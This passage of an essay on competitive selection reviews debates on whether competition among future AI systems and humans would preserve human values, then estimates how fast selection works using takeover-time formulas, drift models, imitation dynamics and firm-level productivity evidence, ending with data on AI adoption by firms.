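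Whether the reply works depends on the investor's goal, as the two investors with equal returns show. If the one who saves less wants to build a hospital in a hundred years, he can copy his rival, save four-fifths of his return, and lose nothing he cares about. But copying her would defeat his purpose if he wants the money to feed his children this year. The survival index likewise implies that people with different goals can survive together if they are equally patient and equally accurate, but that a goal that requires spending now lowers β.

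In the discussion of the post, Wei Dai raised a related objection, that people care less about the long term than some AI systems might. Christiano thought this would give the AI systems a one-time advantage without changing the basic dynamics. Dai answered that even a one-time advantage could deprive people of much of the future's potential value. Dai also doubted that people could copy a strategy too complex or subtle for them to understand. Christiano replied that he had meant the assumption as a premise for other arguments, and that he worried about people handing their resources to a badly chosen AI that seemed like a good idea at the time.

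Carlsmith lists further handicaps for a good agent. It may refuse to lie or steal, have fragile human bodies to protect, or stop to think about whether its plan causes suffering when a rival would not. He admits that he can search all possible values for one that beats his own, while a real competition may never produce a rival with those values. A faster traveller also gains much less if whoever reaches a galaxy first can defend it easily. One commenter on the talk thought that such easy defence was about 80% likely, and so expected unrestrained locusts to destroy about 20% of the future's value.

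Competitive ability may not fit a single ranking either. In Carlsmith's example, a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land. Still, a small, steady disadvantage adds up. Robin Hanson argues in *Long Views Are Competitive* that the longer a species has a disadvantage, the less likely it is to outlast its rival, so people who care unusually much about the distant future should pay unusually close attention to competition and to what it will let them achieve.

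### The cost of keeping the same values

Copying a rival now and spending later works only if the person who spends later still wants the same things. *Will Values and Competition Decouple?*, an essay on the long-term future of AI, bases its argument on this point. A patient agent must ensure that its future self and successors share its values, which takes effort. An agent that does not mind which successor gains power can skip that effort and grow faster. Some people give to charity while young because they fear losing the wish to give, which leaves them less to invest. Countries that founded colonies often lost control of them, but some of those colonies spread the parent country's influence widely.

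Suppose one family's fortune grows by 5% a year, while another's grows by only 4% because it spends money on educating and supervising its heirs. After a hundred years, the careless family has about 131 times its original wealth and the careful one about 50 times. But the careless family may produce heirs who reject its values for good. If the chance of this is one in ten in each of four generations, the expected wealth still serving its values is about 86 times the original, which is more than the careful family has. If the chance is one in three, it is about 26 times, which is less. Selection may therefore favour a moderate amount of care over either extreme, and the best amount depends on how much the care costs and how reliably it works.

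The essay gives a probability of more than 30% that competition will go on shaping values indefinitely. It presents this as partly reassuring, because an AI devoted to one fixed goal would have to use a lot of resources to preserve that goal each time it was redesigned. Competition would therefore work against fanatics as well as altruists. The opposing view is that software can copy itself exactly and inspect its successors in ways that parents can't inspect their children. If these checks took almost no resources, nobody would gain by skipping them, and values could stay fixed however intense the competition.

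### Millidge's reply

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, questioned Alexander's premise in a talk in December 2025. He argues that if harsh competition destroys everything except fitness, it is hard to explain where human values came from, since evolution is harsh competition. He also points to plankton, which compete fiercely in an ocean that is much the same everywhere, yet no single perfect species has replaced the rest. An organism that uses energy for one ability has less for another, and a species that becomes common creates selection pressure on every other species to evolve against it.

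Millidge thinks that people are kind to one another largely because groups that cooperate outcompete individuals who don't. Affection helps people cooperate, curiosity helps them explore, and anger makes them punish cheats. He doubts that slack, or spare resources, explains this kindness, because organisms that have it mostly drift, and few of the directions they could drift in are good.

He gives six conditions for competition to produce values like these. Agents need roughly equal power, so that a coalition can restrain a bully. They need opportunities for mutual gain. Cheating must be possible, since many values exist to prevent it, but the group must be able to keep it in check. Agents must remember one another's behaviour and be able to communicate. They must also lack the computing power to work out the best moment to betray someone, so that they rely on simple rules such as "don't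 steal".

AI systems might not meet several of these conditions. One could become much stronger than the rest. Others might read each other's internal states, or merge, which would bring a great deal of cooperation without anything like loyalty. A very capable system could calculate each time whether to keep a promise. Millidge accepts that all of this is possible, and someone who appears to be him concedes in the comments on the talk that competition doesn't "systematically or always" produce goodness.

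His view is therefore closer to Carlsmith's than their starting points suggest. Carlsmith also allows that some good things may come with competitive success. Even locusts would need to build spaceships and solve new problems, and if any mind that can model itself is conscious, their world would contain a lot of consciousness. He is more doubtful about pleasure, beauty and kindness to the weak. They still disagree about how closely what people value is tied to what wins. The human case can't settle this, because humans are judging the process that gave them their standards, and the winners of a quite different competition might approve of their own values just as much.

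Some of the commenters on Millidge's talk also distinguish cooperation from care. Someone who cooperates only because it benefits them will stop when it no longer does, much as a child stops relying on his parents for lifts once he is old enough to drive. Companies keep agreements and guard their reputations, but a world that contained only companies would have nobody in it who could benefit. Another commenter did not find people's treatment of other species encouraging. Competition can favour decency between parties that can help or hurt each other, but there is much less reason to expect it to favour decency towards anyone who has nothing to offer and cannot retaliate.

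## How long selection takes

Even a trait that competition clearly favours can take centuries to spread. Premise 3 of the argument about speed is that, at past rates of growth and turnover, the sorting took decades to centuries. Whether this premise is true depends mostly on s, the growth advantage.

### The takeover time

The takeover time is the number of years a favoured type needs to rise from one share of a population, x₀, to a larger one, x₁. It is easiest to find from the odds, meaning the type's share divided by its rival's share, or x/(1 − x). A type with 1% of an industry has odds of 1 to 99. The odds grow at the rate s, so after T years they have risen by a factor of e^(sT):

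x₁/(1 − x₁) = e^(sT) × x₀/(1 − x₀)

Taking logarithms and solving for T gives

T = (1/s) ln[x₁(1 − x₀) / (x₀(1 − x₁))]

Dividing the replicator equation by x(1 − x) and integrating gives the same formula. Its growth rates compound continuously, so for workshops that grow by 10% and 5% a year, s = ln 1.10 − ln 1.05, or about 4.7%. A rise in share from 10% to 50% then takes 47 years, as in the potters' town.

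The table gives the number of years a type needs to reach half of a population.

| Growth advantage (s) | Starting from 0.1% | Starting from 1% | Starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% a year | 1,381 | 919 | 439 |
| 2% a year | 345 | 230 | 110 |
| 10% a year | 69 | 46 | 22 |
| 50% a year | 14 | 9 | 4 |

Halving s doubles the time. The starting share matters much less because the time depends on its logarithm. At s = 2% the odds double about every 35 years, so halving the starting share adds only about 35 years. A type that starts at one in a million takes three times as long as one that starts at 1%, although its share is ten thousand times smaller.

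A type's share grows slowly at first. A type with a 2% advantage takes 230 years to go from 1% to 50%, and 120 of those years pass before it reaches 10%.

Rising from a 1% share to half takes about 460 years with an advantage of 1% a year and 31 years with an advantage of 15%, which is roughly the range meant by "decades to centuries". An advantage of 50% could transform an industry within a decade, so premise 3 implies that advantages that large have been rare or haven't lasted.

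### What makes selection slow

Many traits have little effect on growth. Suppose a potter finds a way to cut his costs by 1%, from £9 a pot to £8.91. His profit per pot rises from £1 to £1.09, and if he reinvests all of it, his business grows by 5.45% a year instead of 5%. At a constant price, his method would take more than a thousand years to go from 1% of the trade to half. If all the potters spent half their profits on themselves, it would take about two thousand years.

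Models of investors give similarly long times when economists fit them to real markets. Yan (2008), in *Natural Selection in Financial Markets*, found that accurate investors displace otherwise similar but mistaken ones, but that the process is "excessively slow". Easley and Yang, in *Loss Aversion, Survival and Asset Prices*, studied an investor who minds losses more than he enjoys gains of the same size. After a hundred years he still had, on average, more than half of his original share of wealth. If he began with half of all wealth, that implies an s of at most about 1% a year.

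Easley and Yang found that, with s this small, making the loss-averse investor about 2% more patient could be enough for him to dominate the market in the long run, much as patience made up for Ben's bad forecasts. They also found that he could lose his influence well before he lost his wealth. He chose not to hold shares, so his rival determined the reward for holding them even while the loss-averse investor was still rich. The takeover time can therefore be longer than the time a society has before competition changes an outcome.

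Slack and protection also reduce s. If a guild fixes the output of every workshop, a potter with low costs gets richer but can't gain market share, so s is zero. A subsidy like the rich uncle's can do the same. *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (Blume and Easley, 2008) quotes a passage in which Friedman allowed for this, saying that a business losing resources can survive only if someone adds more from outside.

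Selection takes longer when firms sometimes lose the trait it favors. Suppose the workshops with the £8 method have an advantage of 5% a year, but each year 3% of them slip back into the old method, perhaps because the one person who understood the new one has left. While the new method is rare, it gains only 2% a year on the old one, and its share of the trade stops growing at 40%, where the losses cancel the gains. If only 1% slip back each year, the new method reaches half of the trade, but it takes 122 years from a 1% start, compared with 92 if none slip back.

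Long-lived equipment can slow the spread of even a method with a large advantage. Suppose that a pot costs £9 to make by the old method, of which £3 pays for the kiln. If the new method pushes the price of a pot below £9, a potter who already has an old kiln will keep using it as long as the price stays above £6, but he won't build another. If kilns last forty years and their ages are evenly spread, half of the old ones are still in use twenty years after people stop building them. Long careers have the same effect where people seldom retrain. If potters work for forty years and only apprentices learn the new method, half of all potters still use the old one after twenty years.

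Selection is also slow if it works only through deaths and the units live a long time. Suppose firms last twenty years on average, never change size, and differ only in how often new firms copy them. A 10% advantage per generation is only 0.5% a year, so the favoured type would take 919 years to grow from 1% to 50% of firms. Among states that last two hundred years, the same change would take more than 9,000 years with the same advantage per generation. Conquest and growth can make the change among states much faster.

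### Luck and small numbers

The takeover formula leaves out luck. Suppose two potteries start at the same size and the better one grows 2 percentage points a year faster on average, but luck makes this gap vary from year to year with a standard deviation of 20 points. The better pottery's expected lead grows in proportion to time, while the effect of luck grows only with the square root of time because good and bad years partly cancel. After 25 years, the worse pottery has about a 31% chance of being the larger one. The chance is still 16% after a century and about 2% after 400 years.

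Scholl, Calinescu and Farmer (2020), in *How Market Ecology Explains Market Malfunction*, reach the same figure for investment strategies. They compare strategies by the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return divided by the standard deviation of returns. Holding the S&P index of American shares has a ratio of about 0.5. It takes about (z/ΔS)² years of data to be confident, at z standard deviations, that another strategy's ratio is higher by ΔS. If the other strategy's ratio is 0.6, which is 20% higher, confidence at two standard deviations takes (2/0.1)² = 400 years of data.

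Scholl and colleagues also simulated a market with three strategies. Value investors bought shares that looked cheap given their dividends, trend followers bought shares that were rising, and noise traders traded largely at random. On average, wealth moved towards a point where all three earned the same return. But luck dominated individual runs, and after 200 simulated years the market was often more than 20% away from that point.

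They then varied the share of returns each strategy reinvested, over a thirtyfold range, and the speed of approach stayed roughly the same. Changing the noise traders' volatility had a substantial effect. The weak effect of reinvestment makes sense, because reinvesting more magnifies the effects of a firm or fund's bad luck as well as its skill. Where luck is the main obstacle to selection, reinvesting more may not separate skilled firms from unskilled ones any sooner.

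Farmer's *Market force, ecology and evolution* (2000) gives a shorter estimate, that markets take years to decades to become efficient if investors move capital at typical rates. That seems more plausible for a large and obvious opportunity than for a strategy only slightly better than the rest.

Luck matters less in a larger population. With a hundred separate pairs of potteries like the pair above, the average gap has a standard deviation of 2 points instead of 20, and the better method is two standard deviations ahead after four years instead of 400. This requires each pottery's luck to be independent of the others'. A shortage of the clay that only the better method uses would hurt all hundred potteries that use it at once.

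In a small population, the better type may never win. Biologists call random change in the make-up of a population genetic drift, and Krug (2018), in *Population Genetics and Evolution*, explains it with the Moran model, which has a fixed number of individuals, N. At each step one individual reproduces, and its offspring replaces an individual that the model picks at random. The favoured type is 1 + s times as likely to reproduce as the other, where s is now an advantage per generation of N steps. If n individuals start with the favoured type, the probability that it takes over the whole population is

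[1 − (1 + s)^(−n)] / [1 − (1 + s)^(−N)]

Suppose s is 2% and a tenth of the population starts with the favoured type. With ten individuals, the probability that this type takes over the whole population is 11%, barely more than the 10% it would be with no advantage. The probability is 21% with a hundred individuals and 86% with a thousand. As a rule, selection outweighs drift when s is much larger than 1/N, but for ten workshops 1/N is 10%, which is larger than s.

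New types face this problem even in a large population, because they start out rare. Krug shows that a type that begins in one individual takes over with a probability of only about s, so about 98% of types with a 2% advantage die out by chance. If someone tried a method with that advantage once every ten years, the first successful attempt would come after about five hundred years on average, and the takeover would then take additional time.

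Real firms differ in size, and one lucky firm can grow to make up half of an industry, so the effective number of units is smaller than the number of firms.

### How imitation shortens the time

When owners copy one another, a practice can spread without its first users growing. Fontanari (2024), in *Imitation dynamics and the replicator equation*, describes a population in which nobody grows or dies. Members occasionally compare their latest payoff with that of someone they meet at random. If the other person did better, they copy that person's strategy with a probability proportional to the difference. In a large population, the shares of two strategies then follow the same replicator equation as before, but s now depends on the average gap in payoffs and on how often people compare, rather than on how fast firms grow.

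Suppose a potter who compares himself with another has a 10% chance of copying him for each £1 by which the other earns more per pot. The £8 method earns £1 more than the £9 method. If each potter makes one comparison a year, s is 10%, and the better method goes from a tenth of the potters to half in about 22 years. If they compare every month, s is 120% and the rise takes less than two years. Growth alone took 47. (With only ten potters, chance would make the actual times vary a lot.)

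There is some reason to expect people to copy in this way. The economist Schlag found that the rule an individual would most prefer is never to imitate someone who did worse, and to imitate someone who did better with a probability proportional to the difference in how well they did. Blume and Easley, however, think the replicator equation describes imitation only under special and unlikely assumptions about what people can observe, and that economists often use it simply because it is available.

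They also point out that imitation is faster than trade in some markets and slower in others. In the housing market of Ithaca, New York, sales are slow, so people may learn from one another faster than trade moves wealth between them. In a large financial market, trade is very fast and learning may be much slower, so the movement of wealth probably matters more.

Others can copy a practice only if they can see it. *Evidence of cultural group selection in territorial lobstering in Maine* illustrates this with groups of lobster fishers. A neighbouring group can see the radio antennas on boats and start using radios too. It can't see a good bookkeeping system, which might spread only because groups without one tend to fail. Winter's point about unwritten routines suggests that much of what makes a firm profitable is also hard for other firms to see, so the traits that matter most may spread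 only as fast as firms with them grow and firms without them fail.

Imitation still depends partly on selection, because it needs differences in success to give it a direction. According to *Effects of Conformism on the Cultural Evolution of Social Behaviour*, copying successful people can spread a behaviour much as natural selection spreads a gene, while copying people more at random produces something like genetic drift.

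Imitators also mostly see survivors. Suppose ten potters borrow heavily to build large kilns, a bad year ruins eight of them, and the other two become the richest potters in town. A newcomer who studies the successful potters will conclude that he should borrow, and the practice may spread even though it ruins most people who try it. *Designing cultural multilevel selection research for sustainability science* compares this to the spread of a virus, since a trait can pass between people whether or not it helps them.

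Copying can also change whole societies without any of them dying out. In *Group Beneficial Norms Can Spread Rapidly in a Structured Population*, Boyd and Richerson (2002) extended a model of imitation to a population divided into groups and found that norms that benefit a group can spread quickly under plausible conditions. But people may not copy passively. After reviewing the evidence in *Cultural group selection and human cooperation*, Smith (2020) concludes that people seem to evaluate norms and reshape them to suit their own interests. Where they do, foresight accounts for part of the speed at which norms spread.

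### Estimating s for a real institution

Suppose profit-sharing firms employ 10% of an industry's workers, and twenty years later they employ 20%. The odds have risen from 0.11 to 0.25, which implies an s of about 4% a year. This calculation uses workers because a count of firms would miss any growth in their size.

This 4% includes firms that copied profit-sharing from others and firms that adopted it because of a new law. To separate their effect from selection among firms, a researcher would have to record when each firm adopted or dropped profit-sharing, how fast it grew, and whether it closed. If firms with profit-sharing grew only 1% a year faster after allowing for closures, growth alone would have taken about 81 years to produce the same rise.

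The researcher would also need to know how much growth varies from year to year and how many firms have luck independent of one another, because drift can also produce a rise that looks steady. Karsdorp, Manjavacas and colleagues call telling drift from selection a fundamental problem in research on cultural change, and they trained a neural network to do it using simulated histories of each (*Classifying evolutionary forces in language change using neural networks*, 2020). Guerrero Montero and Blythe estimate the strength of selection from a record of changing shares while allowing for drift (*Self-contained Beta-with-Spikes approximation for inference under a Wright–Fisher model*, 2023). Their method suits cultural data such as the historical use of words with similar meanings.

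Neither method can show why the favoured type grew faster. Perhaps only firms that were already growing could afford to share profits. Comparing each firm's growth before and after it adopted profit sharing would help, as would finding a case where something unrelated to growth, such as a regional law, determined which firms adopted it.

For an institution that belongs to whole states, such as a type of constitution, there may be only a few dozen states to compare and a handful of changes in a century. The data might then not distinguish an s of 0.5% a year, at which selection takes about 900 years, from an s of 5%, at which it takes about 90.

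## Selection among firms

Factories are easier to study than constitutions, because there are many more of them and governments have recorded their inputs and outputs for decades. Economists can use these records to test whether efficient firms survive and grow more than inefficient ones (premise 1) and by how much (premise 3).

### The gaps that competition leaves

Firms in the same industry differ widely in efficiency, which suggests that competition does not remove inefficient firms quickly. Economists usually measure efficiency by total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of all measured inputs, including labour, capital and materials. Syverson (2010), in *What Determines Productivity?*, reports that within narrowly defined American manufacturing industries, a plant at the 90th percentile of TFP makes on average 1.92 times as much from the same inputs as a plant at the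 10th. In an industry where the gap is one standard deviation wider than average, the ratio is about 2.3.

Output per worker varies even more. Syverson (2004) found average ratios of over 4 to 1 between the same percentiles and over 7 to 1 between the 95th and the 5th. Differences in inputs such as capital explain only half of the 4-to-1 gap, according to *Why do Management Practices Differ Across Firms and Countries?* (Bloom and Van Reenen, 2010).

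Some of the remaining gap may not reflect efficiency. TFP is the output that measured inputs can't explain, so a plant with unusually skilled workers looks efficient if the records include only the number of workers. A wide gap also doesn't prove that selection is weak, because new differences may appear as fast as competition removes old ones.

How long a plant keeps its lead therefore matters. Syverson reports that when researchers predict a plant's TFP from its TFP a year earlier, the coefficient is about 0.6 to 0.8. A plant that is 20% above its industry's average would thus be, on average, 12% to 16% above it the next year. He calls these differences persistent, but selection takes a long time to work, and if a lead kept fading at that rate, half of it would be gone within about three years. A plant whose lead at first made it grow 5% a year faster than its rivals would then gain only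 13% to 28% on them in total.

Plants' advantages may fade more slowly than the coefficient suggests, since an error in one year's accounts makes a plant look good or bad only once, which lowers the coefficient. Some plants may also have a lasting advantage despite the yearly changes. Still, the figures raise a doubt about heredity, because the takeover formula assumes that the favoured type keeps its advantage throughout the takeover, and individual plants seem to lose much of theirs long before it ends.

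The gaps are wider in China and India, where Syverson, citing work by Chang-Tai Hsieh and Peter Klenow, puts the ratio between the 90th and 10th percentiles at more than 5 to 1. Hsieh and Klenow reasoned that a plant that earns more than its rivals from the same labour and capital should attract more of both. As it expands, its price falls, until an extra worker or machine brings in the same revenue everywhere in the industry. If returns still differ, something may be stopping resources from moving, such as a subsidy that keeps a weak plant open or a rule that keeps a strong one small. In *Misallocation and Manufacturing TFP in China and India* (2008), they calculated that if these returns were as even as in the United States, manufacturing TFP would be 30% to 50% higher in China and 40% to 60% higher in India.

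Klenow (2022) says this misallocation may account for about half the gap in manufacturing TFP between China and the United States and a third of the gap between India and the United States. He adds that the plants that produce the most from their inputs also tend to earn the most from them, especially in developing economies. This suggests that the most productive plants there are furthest below the size they would reach if they could expand freely. A country can therefore have large differences in efficiency among its plants but only weak selection for the efficient ones.

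The exact percentages deserve some caution. *Macro and Micro Dynamics of Productivity* (Blackwood, Foster and colleagues, 2021) compared two measures of productivity, one that economists read as a sign of obstacles and one that reflects a firm's underlying strength. In American data, the two were highly correlated and had similar relationships with growth and survival. But estimates of how well an economy allocates its resources depended heavily on the choice of measure.

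Badly managed firms survive in rich countries too. *Measuring and Explaining Management Practices Across Firms and Countries* (Bloom and Van Reenen, 2007) scored the management of 732 medium-sized firms in the United States, France, Germany and Britain. Firms with higher scores were more productive, more profitable and more likely to survive, but the sample still had a long tail of extremely badly managed firms. Bad management was more common where competition was weak, and in family firms that passed control to the eldest son.

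That pattern could come from selection, but it could also come from managers improving because they fear competition. *Management as a Technology?* (Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen, 2015) gives some idea of how much selection contributes, using data on more than 10,000 firms in 30 countries. It compares countries by their average management score, giving larger firms more weight. About a fifth of the differences between countries came from how much extra market share firms gained by being well managed. The rest came from differences in how well the typical firm was managed, which past selection may have influenced but learning, education or law could also explain.

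### Splitting up productivity growth

Another way to measure selection is to split an industry's productivity growth into the part that came from plants improving and the part that came from some plants replacing others. *Aggregate Productivity Growth* (Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan, 2001) does this with records of individual American establishments. Its method resembles the Price equation, with extra terms for plants that open and close.

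Suppose an industry has three potteries. Between two censuses, one of them closes and a new one opens.

| Pottery | Share of hours worked, before and after | Pots per hour, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Ash | 40%, 35% | 1.0, 1.0 |
| Birch | 40%, 45% | 1.2, 1.3 |
| Cedar (closes) | 20%, none | 0.8, none |
| Dale (opens) | none, 20% | none, 1.2 |

The industry's average, weighted by hours, rises from 1.04 pots an hour to 1.175. Write p for a pottery's productivity, x for its share of hours and P for the industry's average, with 0 for the first census and 1 for the second. Then

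ΔP = Σ x₀Δp + Σ (p₀ − P₀)Δx + Σ ΔpΔx + Σ x₁(p₁ − P₀) − Σ x₀(p₀ − P₀)

The first three sums cover potteries that were open at both censuses. The fourth covers new ones and the fifth covers those that closed.

- **Within:** Birch improved by 0.1 and began with 40% of the hours, which adds 0.040.
- **Between:** Hours moved from Ash, which began below average, to Birch, which began above it. This adds 0.010.
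- **Cross:** Birch grew and improved at the same time, which adds 0.005.
- **Entry:** Dale is better than the old average and has 20% of the hours, which adds 0.032.
- **Exit:** Cedar was worse than average and had 20% of the hours, so its closure adds 0.048.

Entry and exit together contribute 0.080 of the 0.135, although Cedar and Dale never have more than a fifth of the industry's hours. Foster and colleagues found a similar disproportion in real data, and it increased with the time between the two measurements. They attribute the increase to selection having longer to act and new plants having longer to learn.

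The second reason makes the entry term harder to interpret. Suppose Dale had opened at 0.9 pots an hour, well below the old average, and later learned to make 1.2. If the second census came ten years after the first, the formula would attribute the whole 0.032 to entry, even though all of Dale's advantage came from learning after it opened. Anyone who used the entry term to measure selection would overestimate selection.

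Errors in the records can also change the split. If a clerk writes down too many hours for Birch at the second census, its productivity appears to fall and its share of hours appears to rise, which makes the cross term too low. Foster and colleagues warn that the contribution of reallocation depends somewhat on the method. They also found that it varies between industries and over time, partly with the business cycle. So no single percentage describes how much of manufacturing's productivity growth selection explains.

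The result was much clearer in retail. *Market Selection, Reallocation, and Restructuring in the U.S. Retail Trade Sector* (2006), by the same economists, found that virtually all of the growth in labour productivity in American retail in the 1990s came from productive new shops displacing much less productive ones that closed, and almost none from shops that stayed open. New branches of large national chains and the closure of single independent shops contributed disproportionately.

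This is strong evidence for premise 1, and the change took only about ten years, which is at the fast end of what premise 3 allows. But labour productivity doesn't account for capital. If the chains' shops sold more per worker because they had better warehouses and computers, some of the gain came from greater investment rather than more efficient use of the same resources.

The retail figures also show why the unit of selection matters. In *The Link Between Aggregate and Micro Productivity Growth*, Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan found that much of the business that moved between shops stayed within the same firm. When a chain closes an old branch and opens a better one across town, the data record an exit and an entry, but no firm has beaten another. The change came from the foresight of managers who compared two sites and chose one. But a chain that opens its hundredth branch is copying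 a way of running a shop, so the retail data may describe selection among shop formats better than selection among companies.

### What survival depends on

Syverson says that more productive firms are more likely to survive, and that researchers have found this in nearly every country, period and industry they have examined. But few records show how many units a plant sold and at what price, so most of these studies measured output by revenue, which doesn't separate producing more efficiently from charging higher prices.

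Suppose two potteries use the same inputs. One makes 100 pots and sells them for £10 each, and the other makes 90 and sells them for £12 each. The second has revenue of £1,080 and the first has £1,000, so a study based on revenue ranks the second as more productive, although it makes fewer pots. It may be able to charge more because its pots are prettier, or because it owns the only stall near the church. Either way, it is more likely than the first to survive a bad year.

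Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson (2008), in *Reallocation, Firm Turnover and Efficiency*, separated the effects of efficiency and demand by studying industries where they could observe each producer's quantities and prices. Producers with higher physical output per unit of input tended to charge less, whereas those with higher revenue per unit of input tended to charge more. Efficiency and strong demand each helped producers survive, but because they push prices in opposite directions, earlier studies based on revenue had underestimated both effects. Selection therefore acts on profitability, which depends on more than physical efficiency.

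This supports premise 2 if the incentive in question is profit. It gives less support to the idea that competition makes production efficient, since a local monopoly can raise revenue just as a better product can. The study also found that young producers charge less than established ones, so measures based on revenue understate the efficiency of new plants. Entry therefore contributes more to productivity growth than earlier work suggested.

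Dosi, Pugliese and Santoleri (2017), in *Growth and survival of the 'fitter'?*, reached a different result for new American firms. More productive firms were more likely to survive, although productivity accounted for only a modest part of the variation in which firms closed. Relative profitability had no significant effect. One possible explanation is that a new firm's current profit is a poor predictor of its prospects. An owner who spends heavily on a second shop may report a loss for years while investors cover it. Productivity based on revenue also includes some of the effect of strong demand, which would leave less for profit to explain.

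The link between productivity and survival can also change. Eslava, Haltiwanger and colleagues, in *Trade Reforms and Market Selection*, studied factories in Colombia, where a trade reform cut tariffs by different amounts in different sectors. They split each factory's profit margin into productivity, demand, mark-ups and input costs, and found that all four helped explain which factories closed. Where foreign competition increased more, productivity had a larger effect on closure. So an efficient factory's growth advantage depends partly on policy, and a government that protects an industry from imports also slows selection within it.

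### Do efficient firms grow faster?

For an efficient firm's methods to take over an industry, the firm has to grow as well as survive, and the evidence that efficient firms grow faster is weak. Bottazzi, Dosi and colleagues (2010), in *Corporate performances and market selection*, followed large numbers of Italian and French industrial firms. The more efficient firms earned higher profits year after year, but neither their productivity nor their profits had much relation to how fast they grew. Many of them apparently did not use their profits to expand.

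*Productivity, market selection and corporate growth* (Dosi, Moschella and colleagues, 2015) extended the comparison to manufacturing in France, Germany, Britain and the United States. It found that productivity and growth were weakly related in all four countries and concluded that selection is weak. Selection had a stronger effect on small and medium-sized firms than on large ones.

However, a weak statistical relationship is compatible with slow selection. Suppose half of the firms in an industry use a method that adds 2 percentage points to annual growth, while luck makes growth vary with a standard deviation of 20 points. The method then explains about a quarter of one percent of the variation in a year's growth, which most researchers would consider negligible. Yet a method with that advantage would spread from 1% of an industry to half in 230 years. If it added 10 points, it would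 explain about 6% of the variation and take 46 years. Given premise 3, we should expect weak relationships in yearly data, so finding one doesn't distinguish slow selection from no selection, and the slope (how much growth the method adds) matters more than the share of variation explained.

Dosi and colleagues also found that a firm's growth depended more on changes in its relative efficiency than on the level. This fits Hsieh and Klenow's picture, in which a firm that improves expands only until it reaches its new best size. A restaurant that has long been the best on its street may have no reason to grow. In such an industry, the more efficient firms can already be the larger ones, even though efficiency has little relation to growth. This differs from the replicator equation, in which a better type keeps gaining share until no others remain. If most industries work this way, selection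 gives efficient firms a larger share of the market without driving out the rest.

Defenders of selection also reply that studies of growth among existing firms miss most of the effect of competition, which comes from the worst firms closing and better ones opening. In the retail data, shops that stayed open had almost no productivity growth, so someone who looked only at them might have concluded that competition had little effect.

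The threat of closure also changes firms that never close. Suppose a potter sees his neighbour go bankrupt and so cuts his own costs from £9 a pot to £8. The decomposition counts this in the within term, even though competition prompted it. Bloom and Van Reenen's finding that management is worse where competition is weak gives this reply some support, though it doesn't show how many managers improved out of fear and how many badly managed firms closed.

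This is a good reply to doubts about whether competition matters, but it helps the argument about speed less. An owner who improves out of fear is using foresight, and he could instead lobby for protection or persuade his rivals to join a cartel. The evidence for premise 1 is therefore strongest for the least efficient firms, which are more likely to close. Among the firms that remain, growth seems to shift business toward the more efficient ones only slowly and incompletely.

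### Firms that use AI

Some firms now use AI much more than others, and some don't use it at all. If firms that use AI grow more and are more likely to survive than firms that don't, AI use could spread by selection. It could also spread as existing firms buy AI, which doesn't require any firm to lose business or close.

Estimates of how many firms use AI vary widely. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), which draws on a US Census Bureau survey, found that 18% of American firms used AI in a business function between November 2025 and January 2026, or 32% when weighted by employment. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, found that 69% of firms used it. Part of the difference probably comes from how the surveys count firms, since the 18% figure gives a two-person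 firm the same weight as a giant one.

Nine in ten executives surveyed in *Firm Data on AI* reported that AI had no effect on their firm's employment or productivity over the previous three years. Selection can act on effects too small for executives to notice. But a growth advantage of 10% a year from AI would be hard to overlook, so if any firms have one, they are probably still rare.

In the Census data, firms that use AI more broadly perform better commercially. This is only a correlation, and Yotzov and colleagues found that younger and more productive firms used AI more. A well-run firm may succeed and also buy AI without the AI causing its success.

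In *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs*, Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026) matched payments data from Ramp, a business-spending company that employs two of them, with workforce records for 21,559 American firms to compare employment before and after firms adopted AI. Firms that spent the most on AI increased their employment by about 10% after adopting it, while light spenders showed no significant change. This is the best sign so far that AI users might outgrow other firms. But some firms may have bought AI because they were already about to expand, and comparing a firm with its own past doesn't rule that out.

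There is a longer record for older kinds of AI, such as machine vision and sales forecasting. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a preliminary paper, used Census data on American manufacturers. In 2021, plants that scored one standard deviation higher on an index of AI use had 1.33% lower total factor productivity, after controlling for size, management, other technology and other factors. Better-run plants may adopt AI first, which would make its effect look better than it is, so McElheran and colleagues also compared plants by whether their managers reported a lack of AI expertise as a barrier. The estimated loss on that comparison was about 44%. They think this figure applies only to plants whose decision to adopt AI depended on having that expertise, not to the average plant.

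Older plants lost the most, and about half of their loss came from abandoning management practices that had worked well, such as regular reviews of production targets. In Winter's terms, the new technology disrupted the routines that had made these plants productive. Young firms had fewer such routines to lose, which could eventually help them displace older firms.

Early adopters later grew faster than other firms. Greater AI use was associated with 0.8% employment growth over four years in which employment in the sector fell by 1.5%. If the 0.8% is extra growth due to AI, the growth advantage is 0.2% a year, and AI users would take about 2,300 years to go from 1% of the sector to half. If instead users grew by 0.8% while other firms shrank by 1.5%, the same rise would take about 800 years. Both figures show that a positive effect on growth can be far too small to reorganise an industry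 in a lifetime. They are not forecasts, because the data predate generative AI and the advantage may increase as firms learn to use the technology.

The growth results also cover only firms that survived. Suppose 100 firms of equal size adopt AI, ten fail during the difficult early period, and the other ninety grow by 5%. A study of the survivors would find growth of 5%, but the group as a whole would have shrunk by 5.5%, and selection depends on the change in the whole group. McElheran and colleagues also found signs of large gains at plants that didn't use AI themselves but belonged to firms that used it elsewhere, so a comparison between plants can give the wrong answer about firms.

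None of these studies shows that AI users are displacing non-users, and none separates selection from adoption by existing firms. Rough arithmetic suggests that adoption is currently much faster. If all AI users grew by 10% relative to non-users, as only the heaviest spenders in the Ramp data did, their share of American employment would rise from 32% to about 34%. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that the share of firms using AI is expected to rise from 18% to 22% within six months. For closures alone to produce that rise, more than a fifth of non-users would have to shut down in that time.

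Much of today's AI use is also easy to copy. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, surveyed 734 executives and found that adoption was widespread but shallow, consisting mostly of subscriptions. Rivals can quickly buy the same subscriptions. Selection would be stronger if the advantage came from reorganising a whole firm around AI, since that takes longer to copy and some firms may never manage it.

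To measure selection directly, researchers would need the same records for AI as for profit-sharing, showing when each firm adopted it, how much the firm grew and whether it closed. They could then apply Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan's method to AI use instead of productivity, and estimate how much of the increase came from firms adopting AI and how much from firm growth, entry and exit.

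## Selection among states and institutions

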